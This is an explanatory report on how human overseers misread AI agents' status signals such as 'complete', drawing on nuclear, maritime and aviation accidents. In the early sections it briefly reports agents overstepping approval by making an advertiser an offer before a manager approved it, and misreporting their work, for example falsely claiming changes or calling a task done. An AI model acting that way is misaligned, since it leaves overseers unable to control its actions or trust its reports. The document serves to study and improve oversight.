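# Misread Status Signals in Human Oversight of AI Agents

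## What is a status signal, and how can it be misread?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or calling other software. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model turns a person's goal into a plan and an "action layer" carries it out with tools, memory and outside services. An overseer is a person responsible for checking, approving, correcting or stopping the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the overseer is often also the user who set the task, and so has to get something done and supervise the agent at the same time.

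A status signal is any short sign of a system's condition that an overseer reads in place of the condition itself, such as the word "complete", a green lamp, a risk score, or the lack of any warning. Overseers rarely watch every step, partly because there is so much material. Passi and Singh describe how researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to reach an answer, and most people will read a status signal instead.

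### Where overseers meet status signals

An online shop might use an agent to handle returns. A customer sends back a $120 coat, and a manager asks the agent to refund the customer. The agent can write to the shop's order database and send instructions to a payment provider, the company that moves money between the shop and its customers' banks. A few minutes later, the manager's screen shows "Refund complete".

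By then the manager may already have read other signals. While the agent was working, the screen may have shown "Processing" or nothing at all. A null output (an empty result, a missing status or no alert) is easy to read as good news even when the agent has stalled. Meanwhile, the agent's actions are taking effect. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in simulated organizations. In one run, an agent offered an advertiser a replacement broadcast slot before the sales manager had approved it. The agent later said that there was no confirmed date, but the offer had already reached the advertiser. Similarly, the shop's agent could email the customer that her money is on its way before the provider has accepted anything.

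The agent may also stop and ask for approval: "Refund $120 to this customer? Low risk." A reader may assume "low risk" covers the amount, the recipient and the shop's return policy when only one of these was checked. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions among the actions that are hard to undo, so the approval request may be the last easy chance to stop a mistake.

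Finally, the agent reports that the task is "complete." This can mean that the agent has finished its own steps or that the person has the result they wanted, and the word alone doesn't show which.

### What counts as a misreading

A status signal can appear under a range of conditions, but the reader takes it to mean only some of them. The misreading is the set of conditions that the reader rules out because of the signal, even though it would also appear under them.

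For the refund, at least four conditions matter.

| Furthest step reached | Where someone could check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent | The log of the agent's outgoing calls | The provider may refuse the request |
| Request accepted | The provider's records | The transfer may wait or fail |
| Record written | The shop's order database | The database may disagree with the provider |
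| Money received | The customer's bank account | The amount may be wrong |

If the agent writes "Refund complete" as soon as it has sent the request, the message fits all four rows of the table. A manager who concludes that the customer has her money misreads it by ruling out the first three rows. A colleague who only wants to know whether the request went out can read the same message correctly. Real systems may not follow the table's sequence. An agent could mark the order as refunded before the provider answers, or without contacting the provider at all.

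Nuclear control room engineers work from a similar idea. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* call for a one-to-one relation between changes in a display and the plant states it represents, and treat a display as ambiguous if it can be interpreted in more than one way. With AI agents, the relation is often many-to-one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The faults were in the program's logic and internal state, but people could not locate the cause through their feedback because many different internal states led to the same visible outcome.

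A reader can misread a signal and still end up with a true belief. If the customer gets her $120, the manager was right, but the same message would have appeared if her bank had refused the transfer. Passi and Singh saw something similar in a computational biology laboratory. An agent was supposed to compute the average speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance. The agent would have passed a check of its output alone, even though its method was wrong.

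The definition lets readers use evidence other than the signal to rule out conditions. Otherwise almost every reading would be a misreading, since a short circuit can light any lamp. A manager who has seen the customer's bank confirm the payment, for example, may reasonably conclude that the money arrived. The error is to treat the signal itself as ruling out a condition when it does not.

### False, narrow, and stale or missing signals

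The simplest case is a false signal, as when the agent reports "Refund complete" although the shop never sent a request. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of the failures users run into when they delegate work, describes a user who discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged. The agent had defined a function but never called it, and reported otherwise. The study distinguishes wrong accounts of what the agent did ("I sent the refund") from wrong accounts of its environment ("the order shows as refunded").

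False signals call for reporting that does not rely on the agent's word alone. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which tested agents' reports on their own progress, concludes that such reports are "useful as diagnostic evidence but unsafe as the sole authority" where trusted events in the surrounding software can supply the same information. In the shop, the screen would show "complete" only after the provider's confirmation arrived, whatever the agent wrote.

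An accurate signal can also mislead when it covers less than the reader assumes. *Understanding refund statuses*, a help page from the payment company Stripe, defines "Refunded" to mean that Stripe has successfully initiated the refund. The money may not have reached the customer, who should receive it after 5 to 10 business days. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, some payment methods also require Stripe to collect the customer's bank details first, and refunds to these are marked "succeeded" once Stripe expects them to arrive. If the customer's bank then returns the money, the status changes to one that requires action.

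*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a less clear-cut example from programming. An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch (uploaded its version of the code) and reported "Done". But it had created the branch in the main repository, while the request it was supposed to update tracked another branch, in the contributor's own copy. The study classes this as overstated success, a category that includes more than two-thirds of the unfaithful claims it catalogues. One could equally call the report true of the upload but false of the task, and it is hard to settle which description is right when nobody has defined "done".

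Better definitions could help a manager who misunderstands Stripe's "Refunded" label, but more truthful reporting would not, since the label is already accurate by Stripe's own definition. Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025) documents a small fix of this kind. "Pending" could mean that the refund was in process, that the shop's balance was too low to cover it, or that the original payment had not yet settled. The new field gives the reason, so a shop can tell whether to wait or add funds.

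Other signals were right when they appeared but have since gone out of date. When a bank cannot process a refund, it returns the money to Stripe, which can take up to 30 days, and Stripe reports the failure in a separate notice. If the shop's software ignores the notice, the manager's screen will keep showing "Refund complete" for a refund that failed weeks ago. The remedy is to show whether a status is current. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines call for time information wherever a reader needs to judge how current a display is. Kubernetes, a system that keeps software running across many computers, can label a status with the version number of the settings it is based on. If the settings have reached version 12 and the status refers to version 9, the status is out of date. Kubernetes also allows the value "Unknown" alongside "True" and "False", so that missing information need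 not be shown as a good result.

If no signal arrives, a timestamp doesn't help, and the overseer needs a health check, which regularly tests whether the system still responds. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes agents that answer such a check with "HealthyBusy" while background approval tasks are in progress and "Healthy" when idle. Its guidance warns that an agent that waits for a human reviewer in the wrong way can block its own health check, and the service then ends the session after 15 minutes without a response. An automatic check can therefore mistake a waiting agent for a failed one. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* reports a related problem with a rule that stopped agents when they omitted an expected progress marker. The rule ended 22.7% of runs for that reason, with their work unfinished, compared with 1.6% for premature claims of completion. A health check also shows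 only that the system responds, so an agent can be "Healthy" and have refunded the wrong customer.

A status report can be false, unclear or out of date, and each problem needs its own remedy. Adding a timestamp to a false report doesn't correct it. Defining "complete" carefully helps little if the agent uses the word for work that doesn't meet the definition, and a true, well-defined report can still become outdated.

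### Commanded state, observed state, end state and mode

Much of the trouble with the refund comes from confusing an instruction with its result. The commanded state is what someone told the system to do, whether or not it happened. The observed state is what a sensor or a new check of the affected system shows. The end state is the actual condition of files, records or equipment when the work stops.

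The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the first part of this distinction "demand" versus "actual" status. Under its guidelines, displays should show actual status where the task requires it and identify which of the two they are showing. Confusion between the two contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Kubernetes makes the same separation in software. It stores an application's desired state separately from its reported status and acts on any difference. If someone has asked for three copies of a program and one fails, Kubernetes starts a replacement.

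In the shop, the commanded state is a $120 refund to the customer. The observed state is whatever the provider's records show when somebody queries them. Those records are better evidence than the instruction, but they do not establish the end state, because the shop cannot see the customer's bank account. A card refund also usually takes days to reach the customer, so when the agent stops work after a few minutes, the money has most likely not arrived. As the manager understands it, "Refund complete" is therefore almost certain to be wrong on the day it appears, however well the agent did its job.

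A mode is a setting that changes what a system does with the same input. Suppose the shop's payment software has a practice mode for training staff, in which the agent's request produces the usual "Refund complete" but no money moves. Mode awareness means knowing which mode a system is in and what it will do next. A manager who thinks the software is in live mode when it is in practice mode may tell the customer to expect her money. This is a mode error, an action or failure to act that suits the mode the person believes is active but not the actual one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends having fewer modes and marking each so distinctly that a user can see at a glance which one is active. Without such a marking, the manager can't tell from "Refund complete" whether the software is in live or practice mode.

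### How misreading differs from automation bias and inattention

Automation bias is excessive deference to a machine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation failed to detect it, or commission errors, in which they follow an automated recommendation they should have rejected.

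Inattention means not looking, or looking without taking anything in. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found complacency when people handle several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of this complacency, "approval fatigue," in which people who use agents stop paying close attention to what they are approving after a long run of requests.

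A manager can defer too much to an agent, or approve a request without reading it, without misreading a status signal. A manager who sees $120 on the receipt and $210 in the agent's request, understands both, and approves because the software is usually right has deferred too much. One who clicks "approve" without reading has formed no view of what the request meant. A misreading can also occur without either fault. A manager who distrusts the agent may check the provider's website, find the word "Refunded", and misread it to mean that the customer has been paid.

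*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers evidence that diligent people go wrong in this way. In the study, 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misinterpreted the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success in finding defects varied substantially. The sample was small, but the results suggest that poor oversight is not always due to a lack of effort.

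The three problems often occur together. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automated checks). In both cases they read more into a signal than it supports, and trust or haste may well sustain the habit. An omission error can also be a misreading of a null output, as when the manager sees no fraud alert and concludes that some system has checked the order for fraud.

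Asking the manager what "Refund complete" means can show whether the manager misunderstood the label or understood it but didn't act accordingly. If the manager answers "the agent sent the request" but still promises the customer that her money has arrived, a clearer label will change little. If the manager answers "the customer has her money", urging more care may only lead the manager to check a second screen that uses the same ambiguous word.

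## What did Three Mile Island and the Royal Majesty show?

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made the same mistake as the manager who misreads "Refund complete". They relied on a lamp that showed whether a valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed. In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts after its main navigation display had presented an estimated position as if it came from satellites for roughly 33 hours. Official investigators traced both misreadings from the wiring and data formats to the people who relied on the lamp and the display.

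### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

In the plant's second reactor, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, which made steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened and let steam out through a drain pipe. An electric current opened a small pilot valve, and the system's pressure then opened the main valve. When the current stopped, the relief valve was supposed to close.

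Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose about 100 pounds per square inch above normal, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut down automatically a few seconds later. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

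The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a lamp in the control room showed only that a valve had been sent the signal to close. The lamp would have looked the same whether the valve was shut, partly open or fully open. The operators thought it meant the valve was shut, and for more than two hours they did not realize that the reactor was losing water through the open valve.

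The lamp was added to the control room because the relief valve had stuck open at the same reactor about a year earlier. But the lamp followed the signal sent to the valve, so it could not reveal that the valve had failed to respond.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of its capacity. The operators drained some of that water through a second line because they thought the reactor had too much.

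### Why the operators discounted the other evidence

The most direct clue was the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve. Under one emergency procedure, a pipe temperature of 200°F was a sign that the valve was open, and under another, operators were supposed to close a backup valve, called the block valve, at 130°F. During the accident the temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe had been hot for weeks because the relief valve or another valve was leaking slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He also knew that the valve had just opened, and expected the pipe to take a while to cool. Both explanations were reasonable in the first few minutes, but residual heat became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot.

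The water level misled the operators more seriously. They had no gauge for the water around the core, so they judged the amount by the level in the pressurizer. That level began to rise within the first minute. The operators were trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, which makes the pressure hard to control, so they cut the flow of the emergency cooling pumps from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. About five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed more water into the pressurizer, so its level kept rising while the reactor as a whole was losing water.

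The gauge correctly showed the level in the pressurizer, but the operators wrongly took a high level there as proof that the reactor had enough water. This second misreading may have mattered more than the first, because the President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps at full flow.

Falling pressure should have made the operators doubt the level gauge. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and found the level very high and the pressure low, a combination he had never seen. An alarm at 4:11 had already signaled high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the reactor building that collects leaks. Soon after 5 a.m., the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were moving steam as well as water. The operators feared the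 pumps would be damaged and switched them off, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

The control room made it hard to put these signs together. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind, and some of the instruments the operators needed were on the back of the control panel. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were lit even on ordinary days.

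In a smaller incident that morning, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but missed two lights showing a closed valve on each of their lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Like the lamp, the running pumps indicated an action but not its result. No water reached the steam generators until the closed valves were found during another check eight minutes into the accident. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome.

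The operators closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m. Accounts differ on why. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor from the next shift suggested it, and also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. This stopped the leak, but no one restored the emergency flow for nearly another hour. The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods.

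### How the Royal Majesty lost its satellite signal

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995. The fullest account of the voyage is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track using GPS positions. The cable to the GPS receiver's antenna ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had separated far enough from its connector to interrupt the satellite signal. The signal returned briefly, then failed for good at about 1:11 p.m.

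The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which starts from a known position and estimates later ones from the ship's speed and heading. The estimate becomes less accurate if wind or current pushes the ship sideways. The wind averaged about 16 knots from the east-northeast. The NTSB calculated that the current from such a wind could carry the ship about 8 miles in 24 hours, and wind against the ship's tall sides would have added to that. When it ran aground, the ship was about 17 nautical miles west of its intended track.

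The receiver signaled the change in four ways:

- It chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch alarm.
- It displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite solution. These labels were very small, on a screen about three inches high in the chart room behind the bridge console. The coordinates kept their usual size and format.
- It closed a switch that could have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
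- It changed the bits in its data that mark a position as valid or invalid.

The last of these should have reached the autopilot, whose displays the officers used most. But the autopilot's program did not check the bits, so it kept steering by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites.

### A status lost between two machines

Two manufacturers had made different assumptions about how a receiver would report a failure. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the association that maintains the data standard for marine electronics, describes them. Raytheon, which made the receiver, labeled its messages "GP", for GPS, whether the position came from satellites or from dead reckoning. Raytheon relied on the invalid bits to distinguish the two and assumed that any connected device would read them. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not expect a device labeled "GP"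 to send dead-reckoned positions. It assumed that a receiver without satellite data would leave the position blank or keep repeating the same one.

In the standard, the field that identified a receiver's mode had no code for dead reckoning. The NTSB still held that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to check the bits, since the company could have done so and claimed compatibility with the standard. During the ship's construction, STN Atlas learned that a radio navigation system called Loran-C would back up the GPS, but nobody told the company that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning.

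The autopilot therefore misread the status before the crew did. Its program ruled out dead reckoning based on the "GP" label and a steadily changing position, although dead reckoning produced both. This would have happened even with nobody on the bridge. The error then reached the officers through the central console, which switched from satellite positions to estimates without any perceptible change, so they could not have found the problem there even by studying it closely.

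AI agents can lose a warning in the same way. If a payment provider's reply includes a field marking a refund as provisional, and the agent's software drops that field, the manager will see only "Refund complete". Training the manager to read the screen more carefully would not restore the missing field.

### Checks that shared the same source

The ship had an alarm for bad position data, but it did not sound. The autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and compared it with the position from the receiver. If the two differed by more than 200 meters, a loud alarm would sound. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates used the same compass and speed data, so they agreed almost exactly.

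The officers had reason to trust the displayed position. They were used to brief disturbances in the GPS signal, which they called "chopping". During chopping, the reported position jumped, the radar map moved erratically and the alarm usually went off. The receiver also chirped and displayed "DR" and "SOL", so the officers had often seen these labels alongside more obvious signs. A complete loss of signal gave fewer obvious signs than a partial one, because the estimated position moved smoothly. The NTSB thought the crew had probably come to rely on the alarm instead of the labels, and so took its silence as evidence of good data. Operators in the North American blackout of 2003 also had a silent alarm system.

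Plotting the position by hand did not help either. The captain required his officers to mark it on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart showed the same wrong position as the console. But after the signal failed, an automatic logger on the bridge recorded courses alternating between 197° and 0° while the ship was steering about 336°, and it continued to do so until after the ship reached Boston.

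Loran-C could have exposed the error, since it calculated positions from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position when the ship ran aground, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with an error that had been growing for more than a day, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the systems.

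### The last evening

At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, and he thought he didn't need to because the GPS and the radar map agreed with his expectation. He told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, but not that he had seen it only on radar.

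The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never found the next buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. The ship struck Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, at 10:25 p.m. None of the 1,509 people aboard were injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost an estimated $7 million.

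A depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes earlier. The crew normally set it to sound when less than 3 meters of water remained under the ship. On this voyage it was still set to zero, as it was in port to stop it from sounding continuously. Like the position alarm, it could stay silent even when the ship was in the danger the officers relied on it to detect.

### Two different gaps in the display

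In both accidents, information that people needed was lost, but at different points. The lamp at Three Mile Island displayed a commanded state as if it had been observed, while the Royal Majesty's console displayed data from a degraded source as if the source were working normally.

The lamp at Three Mile Island did not measure the valve's position. Operators could only infer it from the pipe temperature, the pressure and the water collecting below, so the control room needed a lamp connected to a sensor at the valve. On the Royal Majesty, the receiver had already detected the loss of satellite data and was reporting it in its messages. The console could have shown the change without a new sensor if the autopilot had read the bits marking the data as invalid and passed the result on.

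The crews also met the contrary evidence under very different conditions. At the plant, it arrived within minutes, among more than 100 alarms, and the operators had to decide which signs mattered. On the ship, nothing on the console gave the officers reason for concern for more than a day. Then, on the last evening, the buoys and lights did not match it. Following advice to "check the other instruments" would have required the operators to sort through too many readings, and the officers to interrupt an apparently routine voyage to look for a problem.

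### Were the crews to blame?

The case against the Royal Majesty's officers is that they neglected ordinary seamanship. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, a trade-press column, objects that the official analysis ended up focusing on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". According to the column, the second officer reported a buoy that he had not seen, did nothing to identify the red lights, ignored the discolored water and did not plot a Loran-C position. He could have avoided these failures without understanding data formats.

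The complaint about "basics" overstates what the investigators left out. The NTSB found that both officers could have avoided the grounding by keeping a proper watch, and its statement of probable cause included the second officer's inaction along with poor training and poor design. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had three weeks of on-the-job training, with no set curriculum or exam. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought them and no international rule required them. He had learned mostly by watching the system work normally, so he probably had little experience of its failures.

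The NTSB judged that a connected external alarm, or one that kept sounding until somebody silenced it, would have alerted the crew soon after the ship left Bermuda. It also thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system can fail and what would result, would probably have revealed the weaknesses beforehand. Nobody can test these judgments, but the first is persuasive because a better alarm would not have required the officers to be more careful.

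The President's Commission on Three Mile Island likewise criticized the operators' decisions but blamed their training, procedures and control room design. The best evidence for its view is a 1977 incident at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell and the pressurizer level rose. Those operators also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because of the rising level. Individual carelessness is a weaker explanation when two crews made the same mistake with the same type of reactor. Engineers had also warned of the danger before 1979, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told the plants how operators should respond.

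Davis-Besse also gives some support to the opposing view, because the crew there closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The situation was less dangerous because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, but the incident shows that a crew could deal with a stuck valve much sooner than the Three Mile Island crew did.

Design explains less about why the Royal Majesty's second officer told the master he had seen a buoy that he had not seen. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have failed to show the buoy. The GPS display explains his confidence about the ship's position, but he still reported an inference as a sighting. The master later said he had not checked the position himself because of his officers' buoy reports and the map on the radar display.

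## Why do trained operators lose track of what automation is doing?

The Royal Majesty's second officer had little training on the equipment that misled him. Airline pilots train for far longer and practice failures in simulators, so a lack of training is a less likely explanation for their trouble with automation. Much of the research on mode awareness comes from their "glass cockpits", where computer screens replaced most of the dials and a Flight Management System could follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots now supervised a system that did much of the flying. Earl Wiener, who studied these cockpits, said crews most often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

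### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training for the aircraft. Each flew for about an hour, with an instructor playing both the other pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods had collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by the automation, and they built the flight around the situations that seemed to cause trouble. They tested the pilots with events, such as a failed guidance signal, and with questions, which they asked in quiet stretches so that the pilots could answer with the instruments in front of them.

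Most pilots had no difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but they did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the 20 pilots how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle pushes the throttles forward to takeoff power, and below 64 knots it will push them forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines' thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of the 16 realized their mistake when asked directly, and two others thought they might hold the throttles back by hand as a precaution. The other four pilots answered correctly at once, but one of them believed he was following standard procedure and did not know why the step was needed.

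The cockpit showed the difference with two labels. One appears while the autothrottle has control, and the other replaces it at 64 knots, when the pilot can move the throttles by hand. But only five pilots expected to see both labels during the takeoff run, and three could not name either.

In a second probe, on final approach at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indication and the guidance bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and the aircraft continued down at its current rate. A warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the main display. Sarter and Woods observed this delay but did not time it. They concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to signal a fault.

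Pilots also confused giving the automation a target with telling it to act. On 11 occasions they entered a new value, such as an altitude, without switching on the mode that would use it, and some were then surprised that the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods contrast this with a human colleague, who would understand that a new altitude is meant to be flown. Nine of the 11 omissions came from the pilots in training, so practice seems to help.

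The experienced pilots did markedly better on only three tasks, and the aborted takeoff was not one of them. A pilot may fly for years without having to abort a takeoff at low speed, and so never learn that the method he plans to use would fail. One participant said afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this." The simulator also revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys of pilots had suggested.

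These results do not show how often pilots make such errors in ordinary flying, because the researchers chose situations they expected to be difficult. The pilots also described the aborted takeoff instead of performing it, and they had no independent colleague to catch their mistakes. The descriptions are still worrying, because a pilot who forgets the autothrottle when answering a question on the ground is unlikely to remember it in an emergency.

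### Looking at a label without understanding it

Later studies used more realistic simulations. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran complete simulated missions on the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all. Sarter and Woods suggest that the aircraft's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its systems may have been responsible.

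*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes another study, which tracked the eye movements of 20 pilots flying a simulated Boeing 747-400. The researchers deliberately changed some mode labels and included another glideslope failure signaled only by missing indications. The pilots came from two US airlines and flew only the 747-400. As in the 1993 study, an experimenter took the second pilot's role, so the results describe individuals more than crews.

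In one event, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it level when it reached the point where it was supposed to start descending. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the correct mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain it.

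The label was correct and clearly visible. Mumaw and Billman think the nine may not have registered which mode it named, or may not have known what that mode would do. Eye tracking cannot show which explanation is right, because people can look at a word while thinking of something else. A more prominent label could help a pilot who overlooked the letters, but it would not help one who read "VNAV ALT" correctly and still expected the aircraft to descend.

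Making labels more prominent also appears to have limited effect. On Boeing's displays, a green box briefly surrounds a mode label when it changes. According to company research cited in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), pilots still miss 30 to 40 percent of the changes.

### Mode changes that nobody commanded

On a simple device, such as an early word processor, the mode changes only when the user changes it. A Flight Management System also makes indirect mode changes, which happen without a direct command. The trigger may be an earlier input, a condition the sensors detect, or a limit built in to protect the aircraft. For example, the system changes mode when the aircraft levels off at a chosen altitude. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver made an indirect mode change when it switched to dead reckoning.

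Indirect changes are harder to track than deliberate ones. A pilot who presses a button knows that something should have changed and when to look for it. With an indirect change, the pilot has to predict when it will happen or keep watching the label, which is impractical during a busy approach. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) paraphrases pilots as saying that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

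Rosenkrans describes a 2007 incident in which the captain of a Boeing 737-700 set the autopilot to turn to an assigned heading. The aircraft hit another plane's wake turbulence, and the autopilot changed to a mode that did not stop the turn at that heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course. In a simulator experiment reported in 1995, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced each change as usual, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

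An indirect mode change can also start with a pilot's own action, as in the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore that Sarter and Woods discuss. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of its previously selected altitude and had automatically entered a mode for capturing it. In that mode, selecting a lower altitude also activated "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the automation held the chosen speed by descending steeply, regardless of the altitude limits in the flight plan. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late for the idling engines to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to expect or check for a mode change.

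Indirect mode changes also mean that operators can make a mode error by doing nothing. With the word processors studied in early research, users had to type or press something before a mistaken belief about the mode could do harm. An autopilot in the wrong mode keeps flying the aircraft, so the crew errs by failing to step in.

Woods and Sarter conclude that automation is most likely to surprise users when it acts without an immediate instruction, they have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. Crews can be surprised even when the mode hasn't changed. If ice builds up on the wings, an autopilot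 can compensate without any sign of difficulty until it reaches the limit of its authority, and then leave the crew with an aircraft that is already hard to control.

### One display for two machine states

Even an operator who understands a machine perfectly can make some mode errors. Asaf Degani, a researcher on cockpit automation, explained why using state diagrams, which show each condition a machine can be in as a box and each event that moves it between conditions as an arrow. A second diagram can show how the user thinks the machine works. If this diagram lacks a box or an arrow, the user will sometimes predict wrongly, as the 737 pilots did with the autothrottle. Better training can correct that, but even if the two diagrams match exactly, the user needs to know which box the machine is in now.

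Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, illustrate the problem with an incident in Degani's own car. On a rainy night, in slow highway traffic, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about 10 miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal to slow down on the ramp. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car surged toward a busy intersection. He lost control of the car, but no other cars were there.

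The cruise control could be switched on with no speed set, or it could be set to 40 while the driver overrode it with the gas pedal. The switch was in the same position in both states, no light showed that a speed was set, and the car behaved the same way while the driver's foot was on the pedal. When the speed fell to 40, the car would hold that speed only if it had been set. Otherwise, it would keep slowing down.

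Let *d(s)* be what the user can see when the machine is in state *s*, and let *f(s, e)* be the state it enters after event *e*. The user cannot predict the result of *e* if two states *s₁* and *s₂* look the same, so that *d(s₁) = d(s₂)*, but *f(s₁, e)* and *f(s₂, e)* behave differently. In the car, *e* is the speed falling to 40. Studying the manual would not have helped Degani, because he could have memorized the whole diagram and still not known which of the two states the machine was in.

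He had set the speed himself and arguably should have remembered it. Andre and Degani deliberately leave memory out of their analysis because they think a display should let people work out the current state without recalling what they did earlier. Many everyday devices fail this demanding standard. It is more reasonable when a long time passes between setting a mode and encountering its effects, or when someone else may have changed the setting.

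Some cockpit displays are nearly this ambiguous. On one aircraft that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle in the same window. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees, so the pilot had to check a separate mode indication to tell them apart. The official report on a 1992 A320 crash in France attributed the steep descent to an unintentional command by a crew who believed a different vertical mode was active.

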